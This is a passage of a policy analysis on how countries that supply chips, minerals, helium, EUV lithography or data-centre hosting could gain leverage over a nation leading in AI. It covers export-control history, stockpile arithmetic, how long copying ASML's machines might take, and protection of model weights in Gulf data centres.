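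| DRAM | South Korea, United States, China | 67%, 21%, 9% |
| HBM | South Korea (SK hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron) | Nearly all |
| Packaging for leading AI chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | Nearly all |

Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in stressing Taiwan's importance. But Taiwan's share of AI processors is probably above 78%, because TSMC makes them for the four leading American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon). The American share of memory is less secure than it looks, since Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

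A partial ban on HBM would hurt more than a partial ban on processor wafers. According to Epoch AI, the four designers used only about 11% of the world's capacity for advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, while phones, PCs and other products used the rest. If Taiwan sold American companies a tenth fewer wafers, AI designers could outbid the phone makers. But the same four companies bought nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, so a tenth less HBM would mean roughly a tenth fewer AI chips.

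### Who could cut off China, and who could cut off America?

If China led, the United States and its partners would control nearly every stage in the table. However, they have restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and machines since 2022, and they can't threaten to stop sales they have already stopped. They can threaten to ban what they still sell, such as older lithography machines and their spare parts, or offer to lift a ban if China keeps its promises. If China took the lead despite these controls, it would also have shown that it could manage without much of what they withheld.

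If the United States led in AI, its most important suppliers would depend on it for technology as well as protection. Lin reports that American companies supply between 75% and 100% of several kinds of machine for adding thin films to wafers. Taiwan's chip plants would struggle to keep running without American parts and servicing, so the United States could answer a Taiwanese export ban with one of its own.

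China would be much more willing to cut off an American leader. It mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91% of them, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The US Geological Survey's *Gallium* (2026) puts China's share of primary (newly extracted) gallium at 99%. Rare earths go into the magnets of electric motors, gallium into radar and power electronics, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses. AI processors are mostly silicon and contain little of these materials, so a Chinese ban would probably hurt American makers of cars, aircraft and weapons before it hurt AI companies.

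These minerals are less rare than China's market share suggests. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) found that in 2023 China was the largest producer of 39 minerals but had a much smaller share of the world's reserves. China's strength is that it mines and refines them cheaply. Other countries could relearn how to do this, but it would take years.

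China could also blockade Taiwan to stop its chips from reaching an American AI leader, even if Taiwan wanted to keep selling them. A blockade would risk war with the United States and cut China off from the Taiwanese chips it buys.

### What past bans obtained

In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim. Traders soon reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. Japan released the captain on 24 September, but shipments didn't return to normal for about two months. China denied ordering a ban. China had also detained four Japanese businessmen and suspended official talks, so we can't tell how much the disruption to rare earth shipments contributed to the captain's release.

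Prices rose sharply the following year, and Japan looked for other sources. It financed Lynas, an Australian mining company, and Japanese manufacturers found ways to use less of the most expensive elements. Over roughly a decade, Japan reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%, which was still most of its supply. So China may have gained a quick concession but lost some future leverage.

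The American chip controls, by contrast, were meant mainly to slow China down rather than to extract a promise, so they are a better test of how much a ban hurts than of what concessions it can win. On 7 October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of machines for making advanced chips. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added HBM. The Netherlands and Japan imposed controls of their own.

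Chinese companies adapted to the controls partly by stockpiling. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM in December 2024, as the new rules were closing the market. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used older lithography machines to make fairly advanced chips for Huawei's phones, while other companies smuggled hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. The controls also gave Chinese chip plants a reason to buy Chinese machines, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the controls sped up China's efforts to make them.

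Four years after the first controls, China was not far behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model (one anyone can download), from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Hacking is only one skill, and nobody knows how well China would have done with unlimited chips. But the estimate suggests that a long and fairly broad ban can leave its target close to the leader.

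China's own controls began with gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, which observers widely saw as retaliation for the new chip rules. Kumar (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, finds that the United States coped well by buying gallium from Japan, Germany and Canada, and by recycling germanium. This is convincing for germanium, since USGS's *Germanium* (2026) shows that Belgium, Canada and Germany supply 72% of American imports and China 23%. It is less convincing for gallium, because Germany stopped primary production in 2016 and much of the gallium it sells probably comes from China or from scrap. China might have closed this route by restricting sales to Germany as well.

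Rare earths gave China more leverage. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, shortages forced carmakers to pause production at some plants, according to *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback* (Jackson, 2025). The United States responded in May by halting sales of chip-design software to China, then allowed them again in July after the two governments reached a truce. On 9 October, China extended its controls to more elements and to some goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

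The two presidents reached a deal on 30 October in Busan, South Korea. China paused the October controls for a year, promised general licences for rare earths, gallium and germanium, and agreed to drop its investigations of American chip companies. According to Hindustan Times, the United States halved one of its tariffs to 10%, dropped the threatened 100% tariff and suspended a recent expansion of its curbs on Chinese companies. But it kept its main controls on advanced chips. The White House claimed the licences would effectively remove the April controls as well, but Jackson reported that those controls appeared to remain.

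China therefore obtained more in seven months with rare earths than it had in two years with gallium and germanium. Manufacturers had few other places to buy magnets, and their plants stopped quickly. China's main demand was also fairly easy to meet, because the United States only had to withdraw measures it had just introduced or threatened. A laggard demanding large annual payments would be asking for much more.

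The settlement was still in force in late November 2026, but only through short extensions. On 9 November China extended the pause on its October controls to 10 January 2027. Two weeks later it extended the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), points out that licensing rules and a ban on sales to the American military remain. The United States has complained that China has not fully delivered the minerals it promised.

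The deal lasts because each side can still damage the other. Short extensions may help keep both governments to its terms, since each knows that the other can respond to a breach within weeks and neither has to trust the other for long.

### Gas, helium, uranium and transformers

AI data centres need a lot of electricity, but a laggard would find it hard to cut off the fuel supply of either likely leader. The United States is the world's largest producer and exporter of natural gas. China imports around two-fifths of its gas, but gas generates only a few per cent of its electricity. Most of its power comes from coal, which it mainly mines itself. Taiwan is far more exposed, because imported gas generates nearly half of its electricity and its storage tanks hold less than two weeks' supply. A fuel embargo could therefore stop Taiwan from making the leader's chips long before it stopped the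 leader's data centres.

The war in the Gulf also disrupted the supply of helium in 2026. Chip plants use helium to cool wafers and machines and to find leaks, and many of these uses have no good substitute for it. Qatar, which extracts helium from natural gas, produced about a third of the world's supply in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that Qatar halted production after Iranian strikes on its Ras Laffan plant and told customers on 2 March that it could not meet its contracts. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also blocked exports. Prices for immediate delivery more than doubled, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*, and the American supplier Airgas told one customer to expect at most half its normal amount. Qatar said repairs could take up to five years.

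Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025 (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Asian chipmakers turned to American helium. China also bought more from the United States, but in May it was still far from replacing its lost supply, according to SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook* (2026). On 10 July China temporarily banned exports of its own helium, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took as a sign that China expected a long shortage. In October, CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) still described the supply chain as in crisis.

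Even so, production of AI chips kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped, which are AI processors it supplies to Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Broadcom is only one company, and some plants may have suffered, but losing a third of the world's helium supply did not stop the industry, even though helium is hard to replace. Chipmakers had stocks, and they could probably pay more than most other users because helium is a small part of the cost of a chip. The shortage also made Asian chipmakers more dependent on American helium, which gives the United States more leverage if China leads in AI and removes a possible threat if the United States leads.

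Nuclear fuel takes even longer to run out. Russia has more than 40% of the world's uranium enrichment capacity and supplied about a quarter of the enriched uranium that American reactors used in 2023. The United States banned these imports in 2024, with waivers until the end of 2027, and Russia announced its own restrictions on exports that November. American reactors kept running. They refuel only every 18 to 24 months, and their owners hold stocks of fuel.

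New data centres also need transformers, which change the voltage of the electricity supplied to them. The United States imports most of its large transformers, many of them from South Korea and Mexico, and buyers may wait two years or more for delivery. An export ban would delay new data centres but leave existing ones running. China is a major manufacturer of transformers, so the threat of a ban would do little if China were the AI leader.

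### Stock and flow

An export ban stops the flow of new chips but leaves the stock that the leader has already installed. If the leader's computing power would have multiplied by g each year, a total ban lasting t years leaves it with

1 ÷ gᵗ

of what it would otherwise have had. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The total stock grew faster and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled in 2025, because additions had grown even faster in 2023. If additions keep growing at 2.5 times a year, growth in the total will settle at about the same rate.

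| Yearly growth without a ban | Left after one year | Left after two years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 2.5 times | 40% | 16% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% |

These are shares of what the leader would have had without the ban, which doesn't take away the chips it already owns. By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI processor. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total.

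A cutoff would also take time to hurt the leader. Companies need roughly three to six months to install chips after buying them, so probably only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If a chip ban had begun then, American data centres would have kept installing chips they had already bought until spring or summer. A ban on EUV machines would take longer still to have an effect, because plants could keep using the machines they had. It would reduce chip supply only when new plants were due to open, unless ASML also refused to provide spare parts and repairs.

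A leader that ran short of chips could move them from other users to its most important projects. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, together used 15–20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. If the US government gave them all the AI chips the five large companies owned, they would have about 3.5 to 5 times as much computing power. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so this would replace roughly a year of growth. Cloud customers, advertisers and social networks would lose the computing power they had been using, and the government could do this only once.

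Better software would also help. If it let each chip do 50% more useful work every year, a leader with no new chips could do 1.5 times as much work after one year and 2.25 times as much after two. But it would have had the same software without the ban, so it would still be doing only 40% and then 16% of the work it might otherwise have done. The leader might tolerate that if it mainly wants to keep its factories, laboratories and armed forces running.

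The leader would worry more about losing its chip supply if a rival could still expand. A laggard with a tenth of the leader's computing power and its own supply of chips would catch up in about two and a half years if its computing power grew 2.5-fold each year while the leader's stood still. A cutoff that stopped production for everyone, as a war over Taiwan might, would preserve the leader's advantage.

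Chip suppliers have the most leverage while the leader's computing power is growing quickly. Epoch AI doubts that the present pace can last many years, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If growth slowed to 1.3 times a year, a one-year ban would leave the leader with 77% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. Suppliers could then do more harm by refusing to replace chips as they wore out, but this would take several years to matter.

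Stockpiles give the leader more time, but some goods are easier to store than others. The United States uses only about 20 tonnes of gallium a year, so it could keep several years' supply in a small warehouse. Liquid helium gradually boils away, so it is hard to store for more than a couple of months. Chips and memory keep well but soon become outdated.

### What the supplier would lose

The supplier has to be willing to lose its sales. When the United States stopped South Korea from selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, the ban cost the Korean companies little because American designers bought almost everything they could make. Cutting off the American designers would cost much more. The four American designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, and no other group of buyers could replace them soon. China would buy some of the memory, but it makes far fewer advanced processors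 to use it with. TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix are also the three most valuable companies in Asia, excluding state-owned ones, so Taiwan and South Korea would be hurting companies central to their own economies.

China loses much less by withholding rare earths than Taiwan or South Korea would by withholding chips, because it earns far less from rare earths than they do from chips. A threat to withhold a good is most believable when the supplier would lose little and the buyer would struggle without it. This helps explain why China used rare earths against the United States in 2025, while no friendly chip supplier has tried anything similar.

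Friendly suppliers might deter the leader better by acting together. Suppose the leader would gain 10 by breaking a promise to one of them and lose 100 if its chip supply were cut off. It then keeps the promise only if it sees at least a 10% chance of being cut off. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each had a 3% chance of responding to a breach against itself, the leader could safely break its promise to any one of them. If all four agreed to respond to a breach against any of them, but each still decided independently whether to act, the chance that at least one would act would be about 11%, just enough to make the leader keep its promise. But any one of the four could stop the production of advanced chips by itself, so each would prefer that another did it and bore the loss.

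## How fast could an AI leader replace the suppliers it depends on?

A threat to stop selling something works only until the buyer can make it or do without it, and an AI leader would presumably use its AI to work on both. The hardest product to replace is probably ASML's EUV lithography machine, so the time needed to copy it is a rough upper limit on how long a supplier's leverage could last.

### How an EUV machine prints a chip

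Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and no lamp or laser produces it directly. ASML makes it by shooting droplets of molten tin through the machine at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into plasma, an extremely hot gas that gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second.

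Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including glass and air, so the machine needs a vacuum, and mirrors instead of lenses. One mirror collects the light from the plasma, and others direct it onto the photomask. The mask reflects the light in a pattern, which more mirrors shrink and project onto the wafer, where the light alters a light-sensitive coating called the resist. The wafer sits on a stage, a table that floats on magnets and has to stop in exactly the right place for each exposure.

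According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the largest mirrors are a metre across and smooth to tens of picometres, less than the width of an atom. Each mirror still absorbs roughly 30% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections and the source has to be very bright. ASML's *Our business strategy* says the source in the company's first prototype machine, in 2010, delivered one watt. Chipmakers could start volume production only in 2018, when a 250-watt source allowed a machine to print 125 wafers an hour.

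### Why nobody else makes one

ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, according to its *EUV lithography systems*. It buys about 80% of its materials from other companies. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) report in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that ASML has 5,100 suppliers and that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make the mirrors and lasers respectively, and a single mirror can take months to make. A country cut off from ASML and its suppliers would have to replace many of those suppliers as well as ASML.

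Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning skilled people have it but have never fully written it down, so blueprints would not be enough. For example, the exploding tin dirties the mirrors, so engineers pass hydrogen through the machine to protect them. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that learning to manage the hydrogen and control stray particles takes decades. He also points out that Nikon and Canon once dominated lithography but never mastered EUV. So money and long experience with older machines don't guarantee success.

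Copying should still be easier than inventing. ASML had to choose among several kinds of light source without knowing whether any would be good enough, while an imitator already knows which one worked.

### How far has China got?

China's attempt to build its own EUV machine is the best evidence of how long copying takes. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype nearly filled a factory floor and was many times the size of ASML's machine. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, largely because the team had struggled to obtain mirrors like those from Zeiss. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

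By October 2026 the machine still hadn't made a working chip, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. That month a startup called Langdao Silex showed, but didn't switch on, a light source that it said produced over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware suspects in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* that the company measured the power at the plasma, before mirrors absorbed some of it. Another startup, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November. Its founder claims, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, that the company's prototype source can already help inspect chips and develop resists, which are much easier than printing chips.

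China would still need three separate achievements to get from generating EUV light to producing a useful supply of chips, but news reports often treat such announcements as though it nearly had an EUV machine.

| Achievement | What it requires | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Bright, steady light that doesn't ruin the mirrors | Langdao claims 15 watts, while commercial machines need about 500 |
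| Working machine | Source, mirrors, mask and stage that together print a working chip | A prototype that makes light but no chips |
| Volume production | Speed, accuracy and reliability for months on end, with few faulty chips | Not started |

ASML took 18 years to go from its first working EUV prototype in 2001 to chips on sale in 2019. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* puts China about three years into that process. Low and colleagues, who also reason from ASML's history, expect Chinese EUV machines on a commercial scale in the late 2030s. In Kyriasoglou and Engle's *China 15 years behind in developing top chipmaking tools*, the head of Zeiss's chip division calls 15 years a "reasonable assumption". His company benefits if customers think no rival is close, but analysts at the bank UBS also estimate at least a decade.

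Older chipmaking machines show how long it can take to go from first production to commercial scale. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that China has begun making its own immersion DUV machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and a layer of water to print finer patterns. But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts output at about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Low and colleagues don't expect commercial scale until the mid-2030s, even though DUV is much simpler than EUV. China has got further with dry machines, a still older type that uses no water. The manufacturer SMEE says in Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* that its dry machines have processed over 10 million wafers.

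### Would a worse machine be good enough?

Most of these forecasts estimate when China could compete with ASML commercially. An AI leader under embargo would only need to make enough chips, at almost any price. ASML's 2018 light source used two watts for each wafer processed per hour, so a 15-watt source might manage seven or eight wafers an hour, if it delivered that power to the same point in the machine. Matching one of ASML's 2018 machines would take about 17 machines with 15-watt sources. No chipmaker could make a profit that way, but a government that thought its survival depended on AI might pay for it.

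China already accepts a milder form of this waste. Its chipmakers expose the same layer several times with DUV machines to draw lines that an EUV machine prints in one exposure. Each extra exposure costs money, takes machine time and adds another chance of a fault. The Korea Herald reports claims of nearly 3-nanometre chips made this way, though most of the country's advanced production remains around 7 nanometres (the figures name chip generations, and smaller is newer).

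Different methods of lithography might avoid ASML's patents and suppliers altogether. The American startup Substrate announced in 2025 that it would print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator. At launch, its main evidence that this worked was its own images of printed patterns. Canon already sells machines that stamp the pattern into the resist, but the leading chipmakers still use EUV for their most advanced chips.

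Rare earths should be much easier to replace. The elements are so chemically similar that a refinery has to pass them through hundreds of tanks of solvent to separate them, but the process is decades old and companies outside China already use it. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium, one of the heavy rare earths used in magnets, in Malaysia in 2025. The same year, the US government guaranteed a minimum price to MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, so that cheap Chinese supplies could not bankrupt it. Some electric motors use no rare earths. The leader mostly needs money and a few years to build plants, whereas EUV also requires knowledge that only a few thousand people have.

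### Thinking time and building time

AI may speed up research far more than it speeds up building. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science, shows why this matters. If a programme takes a years of thinking and b years of building and testing, and AI makes the first s times faster and the second r times faster, the programme takes

a/s + b/r

years. Suppose copying a machine would take ten years, six of thinking and four of physical work. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the programme takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 years. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another 0.6 years. Doubling the speed of the physical work as well cuts the total to 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 years, so a modest improvement in building and testing saves more than any further improvement in thought.

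The law may understate AI's effect because it treats the amount of physical work as fixed. Better thinking can make some of that work unnecessary. If the four years of physical work consist of eight six-month prototypes, and better simulation lets engineers succeed on the third, the physical work falls to 1.5 years and the total to 2.1. A rich leader could also build several prototypes at once. China seems to be doing something similar, since Asia Times reports that two teams are developing light sources in parallel.

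So how well simulation can replace experiment matters a great deal. ASML says AI could cut the time needed to simulate fluid flow in one part of the light source from 24 hours to seconds, which would let engineers try many more designs. This is a company's claim about what AI could do for one component. ASML also reports significant productivity gains among its programmers but gives no figures, and it says support for EUV machines still relies heavily on human expertise.

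Independent tests can find weaker results than AI developers report. In 2021 Google reported in *Nature* that its AI could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, as well as human engineers or better. Outside researchers who tried to reproduce the method in 2023 found that older software often did better, though Google disputed how they had tested it. Robots are also far from being able to assemble a lithography machine. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) is very optimistic about the future of robots, but gives folding laundry and putting together cardboard boxes as examples of what today's systems can do.

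None of these results measures how much faster a company could develop an entire machine. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody tries to estimate this for any particular technology, and suggests choosing one, stating exactly what the AI can do, and working out how long the job would take. Until somebody does this carefully for EUV, the 4.6 and 2.6 years above are only illustrations, and the split between thinking and building is a guess.

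### Could factories build factories?

Some researchers expect AI to speed up physical work enormously in an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research group Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill divide this explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without human help, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case that industry could eventually double in size every week.

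Binder makes a more conservative calculation that assumes no new technology. He uses American government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today it makes little sense to build many more factories, because nobody would be available to staff them. If robots did the work, the economy could put most of its output into more factories and robots. Binder finds that output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. He expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, because there are few robots now.

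A Samsung engineer who builds AI tools for a chip plant is much more doubtful. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the engineer imagines AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, and guesses that advanced chip capacity would then grow by 17–18% a year instead of 14%, doubling in a little over four years instead of just over five. A new plant takes two to four years to build, ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver a machine, and a wafer can spend months in production. For a new generation of chips, engineers usually spend another year or two raising the yield, the share of chips that work.

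Simulation can't easily replace that last stage, because a change at step 50 may cause a fault at step 350, and some faults appear only when the plant runs at full volume. The engineer thinks humanoid robots wouldn't help much either, because machines already do nearly everything in an advanced chip plant except maintenance and repair. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes a similar delay further along the chain, with each tenfold increase in an AI company's computing power adding about a year to lead times.

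These two forecasts conflict less than they appear. The engineer is guessing about the next two or three years, and Binder also expects a slow start. The engineer also assumes AI that works like a fast office worker, but a superintelligence might find a way to print chips without most of the steps.

Binder's tables, however, show how quickly an economy could make more of what it already makes, not how long it would take to develop a machine it has always imported. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could do the remaining tasks. That works for tasks many people can learn, but extra workers would not help with a task few can learn, such as polishing a mirror to within tens of picometres.

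A supplier like ASML is safest from replacement before the leader has built one good copy of its machine. After that, the leader's robots could help raise production from five machines a year to 500, the kind of growth Binder describes. Suppliers of raw materials have less protection. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's figures, so the leader could pay far more for its minerals without slowing down much.

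### Stealing, hiring and buying

A leader would have much less to work out for itself if it obtained what its suppliers already know. Reuters' sources said the Shenzhen prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers. China offered specialists from abroad signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000, and some specialists at the laboratory worked under false names. The project also took parts from old ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer.

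The Shenzhen project suggests one way a leader might acquire tacit knowledge. About 100 recent graduates take lithography components apart and reassemble them while a camera above each desk records them. People can learn from such recordings, and an AI might learn faster. But the recordings show how a part fits together, and may not show how Zeiss polished it.

An AI leader could steal documents quickly, and with superhuman hacking it could probably steal more of them than any spy agency has so far. Courts are a weak defence: ASML won $845 million in 2019 in a case against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and still does business in Beijing. Stealing a whole machine is harder to hide than stealing documents. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that when a rumour spread in June 2026 that China had obtained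 one of ASML's EUV machines, people ridiculed it. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

An American leader would need to steal much less. The United States already has EUV machines and ASML's light-source subsidiary on its soil. ASML also has engineers in Arizona who repair its customers' machines, and it says about 95% of problems are solved locally. If the Netherlands stopped all servicing, the United States might persuade those engineers to stay and keep the machines running until spare parts ran out. It could also try to buy Zeiss or Trumpf, though Germany would probably refuse. A Chinese leader would have fewer allies among the suppliers but a far larger manufacturing industry. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether a country could lose the race to advanced AI but still win the race to industrial dominance.

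Suppliers and their governments can make the suppliers' knowledge harder to take. The Dutch government is preparing to require research institutions to screen their staff, and ASML lets only selected employees see EUV secrets. ASML also keeps improving its machines. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML is raising the power of its light source from 600 to 1,000 watts and expects its machines to print 330 wafers an hour by 2030. These improvements will keep ASML ahead of imitators, but they won't preserve its leverage over a leader that would be satisfied with a copy of today's machine.

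### Cut off early or cut off late

The leader's AI runs on chips, so cutting off its chip supply leaves it with less AI for building a replacement. How much this slows the leader depends heavily on when the ban begins. Suppose the suppliers act now, while the leader's AI makes thinking only twice as fast and does nothing for physical work. The ten-year programme then takes seven years, with three for thinking and four for physical work. If the suppliers wait three years, the leader may have enough chips to think ten times faster and build twice as fast. The programme would then take 2.6 years, making the leader independent 5.6 years from now, 1.4 years sooner than under the earlier ban.

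This example assumes that the leader's AI stops improving when the ban begins. Better software would shorten both programmes, probably the seven-year one more, because there is more time for the software to improve. The leader could also move chips from other uses to the work of replacing its suppliers. But an early ban would still deprive it of computing power it would have used for that work.

Even on the faster route to replacing its suppliers, a leader that started its programme only after a ban would go 2.6 years without new chips. If its computing power would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, it would end up with about 9% of what it could have had, which makes the ban a serious threat. A cautious leader would start while it was still buying from its suppliers. If it began two years earlier, it would go without new chips for only about seven months and would still have 58% of the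 computing power it could have had. Those figures assume that it has plants ready for the new machines, which it could also build in advance.

Suppliers therefore need to know whether the leader is trying to replace them. They might notice it hiring their engineers, buying old machines or building plants that have no foreign equipment on order, but China kept the Shenzhen machine secret for most of a year. Even when they do notice, the leader may not have broken any promise yet, so the suppliers would have to choose between cutting off a customer that is still paying its share and waiting until a ban can no longer do much harm.

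## What leverage does a country get from hosting foreign AI data centres?

A country that supplies none of the leader's parts may still host some of the leader's data centres. It can shut them down by sending police into the building or having its grid operator cut the power, without using missiles or hackers. How much this worries the leader depends on how much computing power it keeps there and whether anyone else could use the machines.

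### The Gulf projects in late 2026

American companies have gone to the Gulf largely for electricity. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that a new AI campus in the United States can wait years for a grid connection, while Emirati state bodies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. The plans below come from that article, The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) and EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

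| Project | Planned power | Who owns or leads it | First capacity |
|---|---:|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | G42, an Emirati AI company, with American partners | See Stargate UAE |
| Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase | 1 GW | G42, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank | 200 MW due in 2026 |
| Humain's Saudi programme | 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 | The Saudi sovereign wealth fund | Some systems running |
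| Oxagon campus, Saudi Arabia | 360 MW at first | DataVolt will own and run it | Late 2027 |

Khazna is building the Abu Dhabi site. One of its executives said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that the company had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and would hand over capacity to customers in 2026. In late October, however, The National reported that progress was still unclear. After the Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centres, Emirati officials began redesigning the rest of the campus as a network of smaller sites.

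Humain's cloud service was already running government and business work in September, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. But the expanded Nvidia order it announced in October covers at most 84 MW, about 5% of Humain's target for 2027.

The United States decides which chips the UAE and Saudi Arabia may have. In November 2025 it allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the United States to publish those conditions. A July 2026 rule lets G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies bring advanced chips into the UAE without a licence, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). G42 and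 Core42 lose this right on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies, and the rule doesn't specify what that would involve. Saudi Arabia has no such exemption and relies on a licence that the United States can revoke.

The United States keeps some control over chips after they are installed abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts data centres anywhere that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad may need a new American authorisation if a data centre starts using them for such rentals. A host that fell out with the United States could not legally replace its American customers with Chinese ones.

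### How much of the leader's computing power is abroad?

American companies don't publish this figure, but the Gulf's part of it can be estimated from Humain's order, which includes about 6,000 Nvidia B300 chips that need 14 MW. At that rate, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would run about 86,000 B300s. Each does roughly 2.5 times as much work as an H100, so together they would equal about 210,000 H100s. That is about 1.5% of the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents that the five largest American owners had at the end of 2025. The full gigawatt would have been about 7.5% of that stock. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the same gigawatt would be only 3% of it by the end of 2026 and just over 1% a year later.

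The same companies run AI chips in Europe, Japan, India, Malaysia and elsewhere, although their largest training sites are at home. A reasonable guess is that 10–20% of American AI computing power is abroad, and that few hosts have more than two or three per cent of it. If China led, its position could be weaker in one respect, because some of the foreign data centres its companies rent use American chips, and the November rule already restricts them.

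### Holding the machines and running them

If a host's police take over a data centre and send the foreign engineers home, the owner can still cancel the site's passwords from abroad and order the servers to erase their keys. The host can prevent this by cutting the outside cables first, but then the machines may be unable to fetch the keys they need when they restart.

The host would probably want the model weights most. The owner can encrypt them on disk, using mature techniques, and keep the key in its own country. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, so they are exposed while the model runs. The November rule formally dropped a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United States had never enforced that requirement, so protecting weights abroad is largely up to the companies.

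Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model runs. The processor encrypts its working memory or walls it off, even from the people who run the building. It also signs a statement identifying the software it is running, and the owner sends the decryption key only after checking that statement. Companies already sell this for ordinary processors and for Nvidia's recent AI chips, and it works fairly well against a dishonest employee with a password. It is weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University attached a device costing under $1,000 to servers' memory and extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign these statements. With those keys they could undermine the same check on Nvidia's chips. On AMD processors, they extracted secret keys from software running in the protected memory. Intel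 and AMD say their products aren't designed to resist such physical attacks, but a host government is well placed to carry one out.

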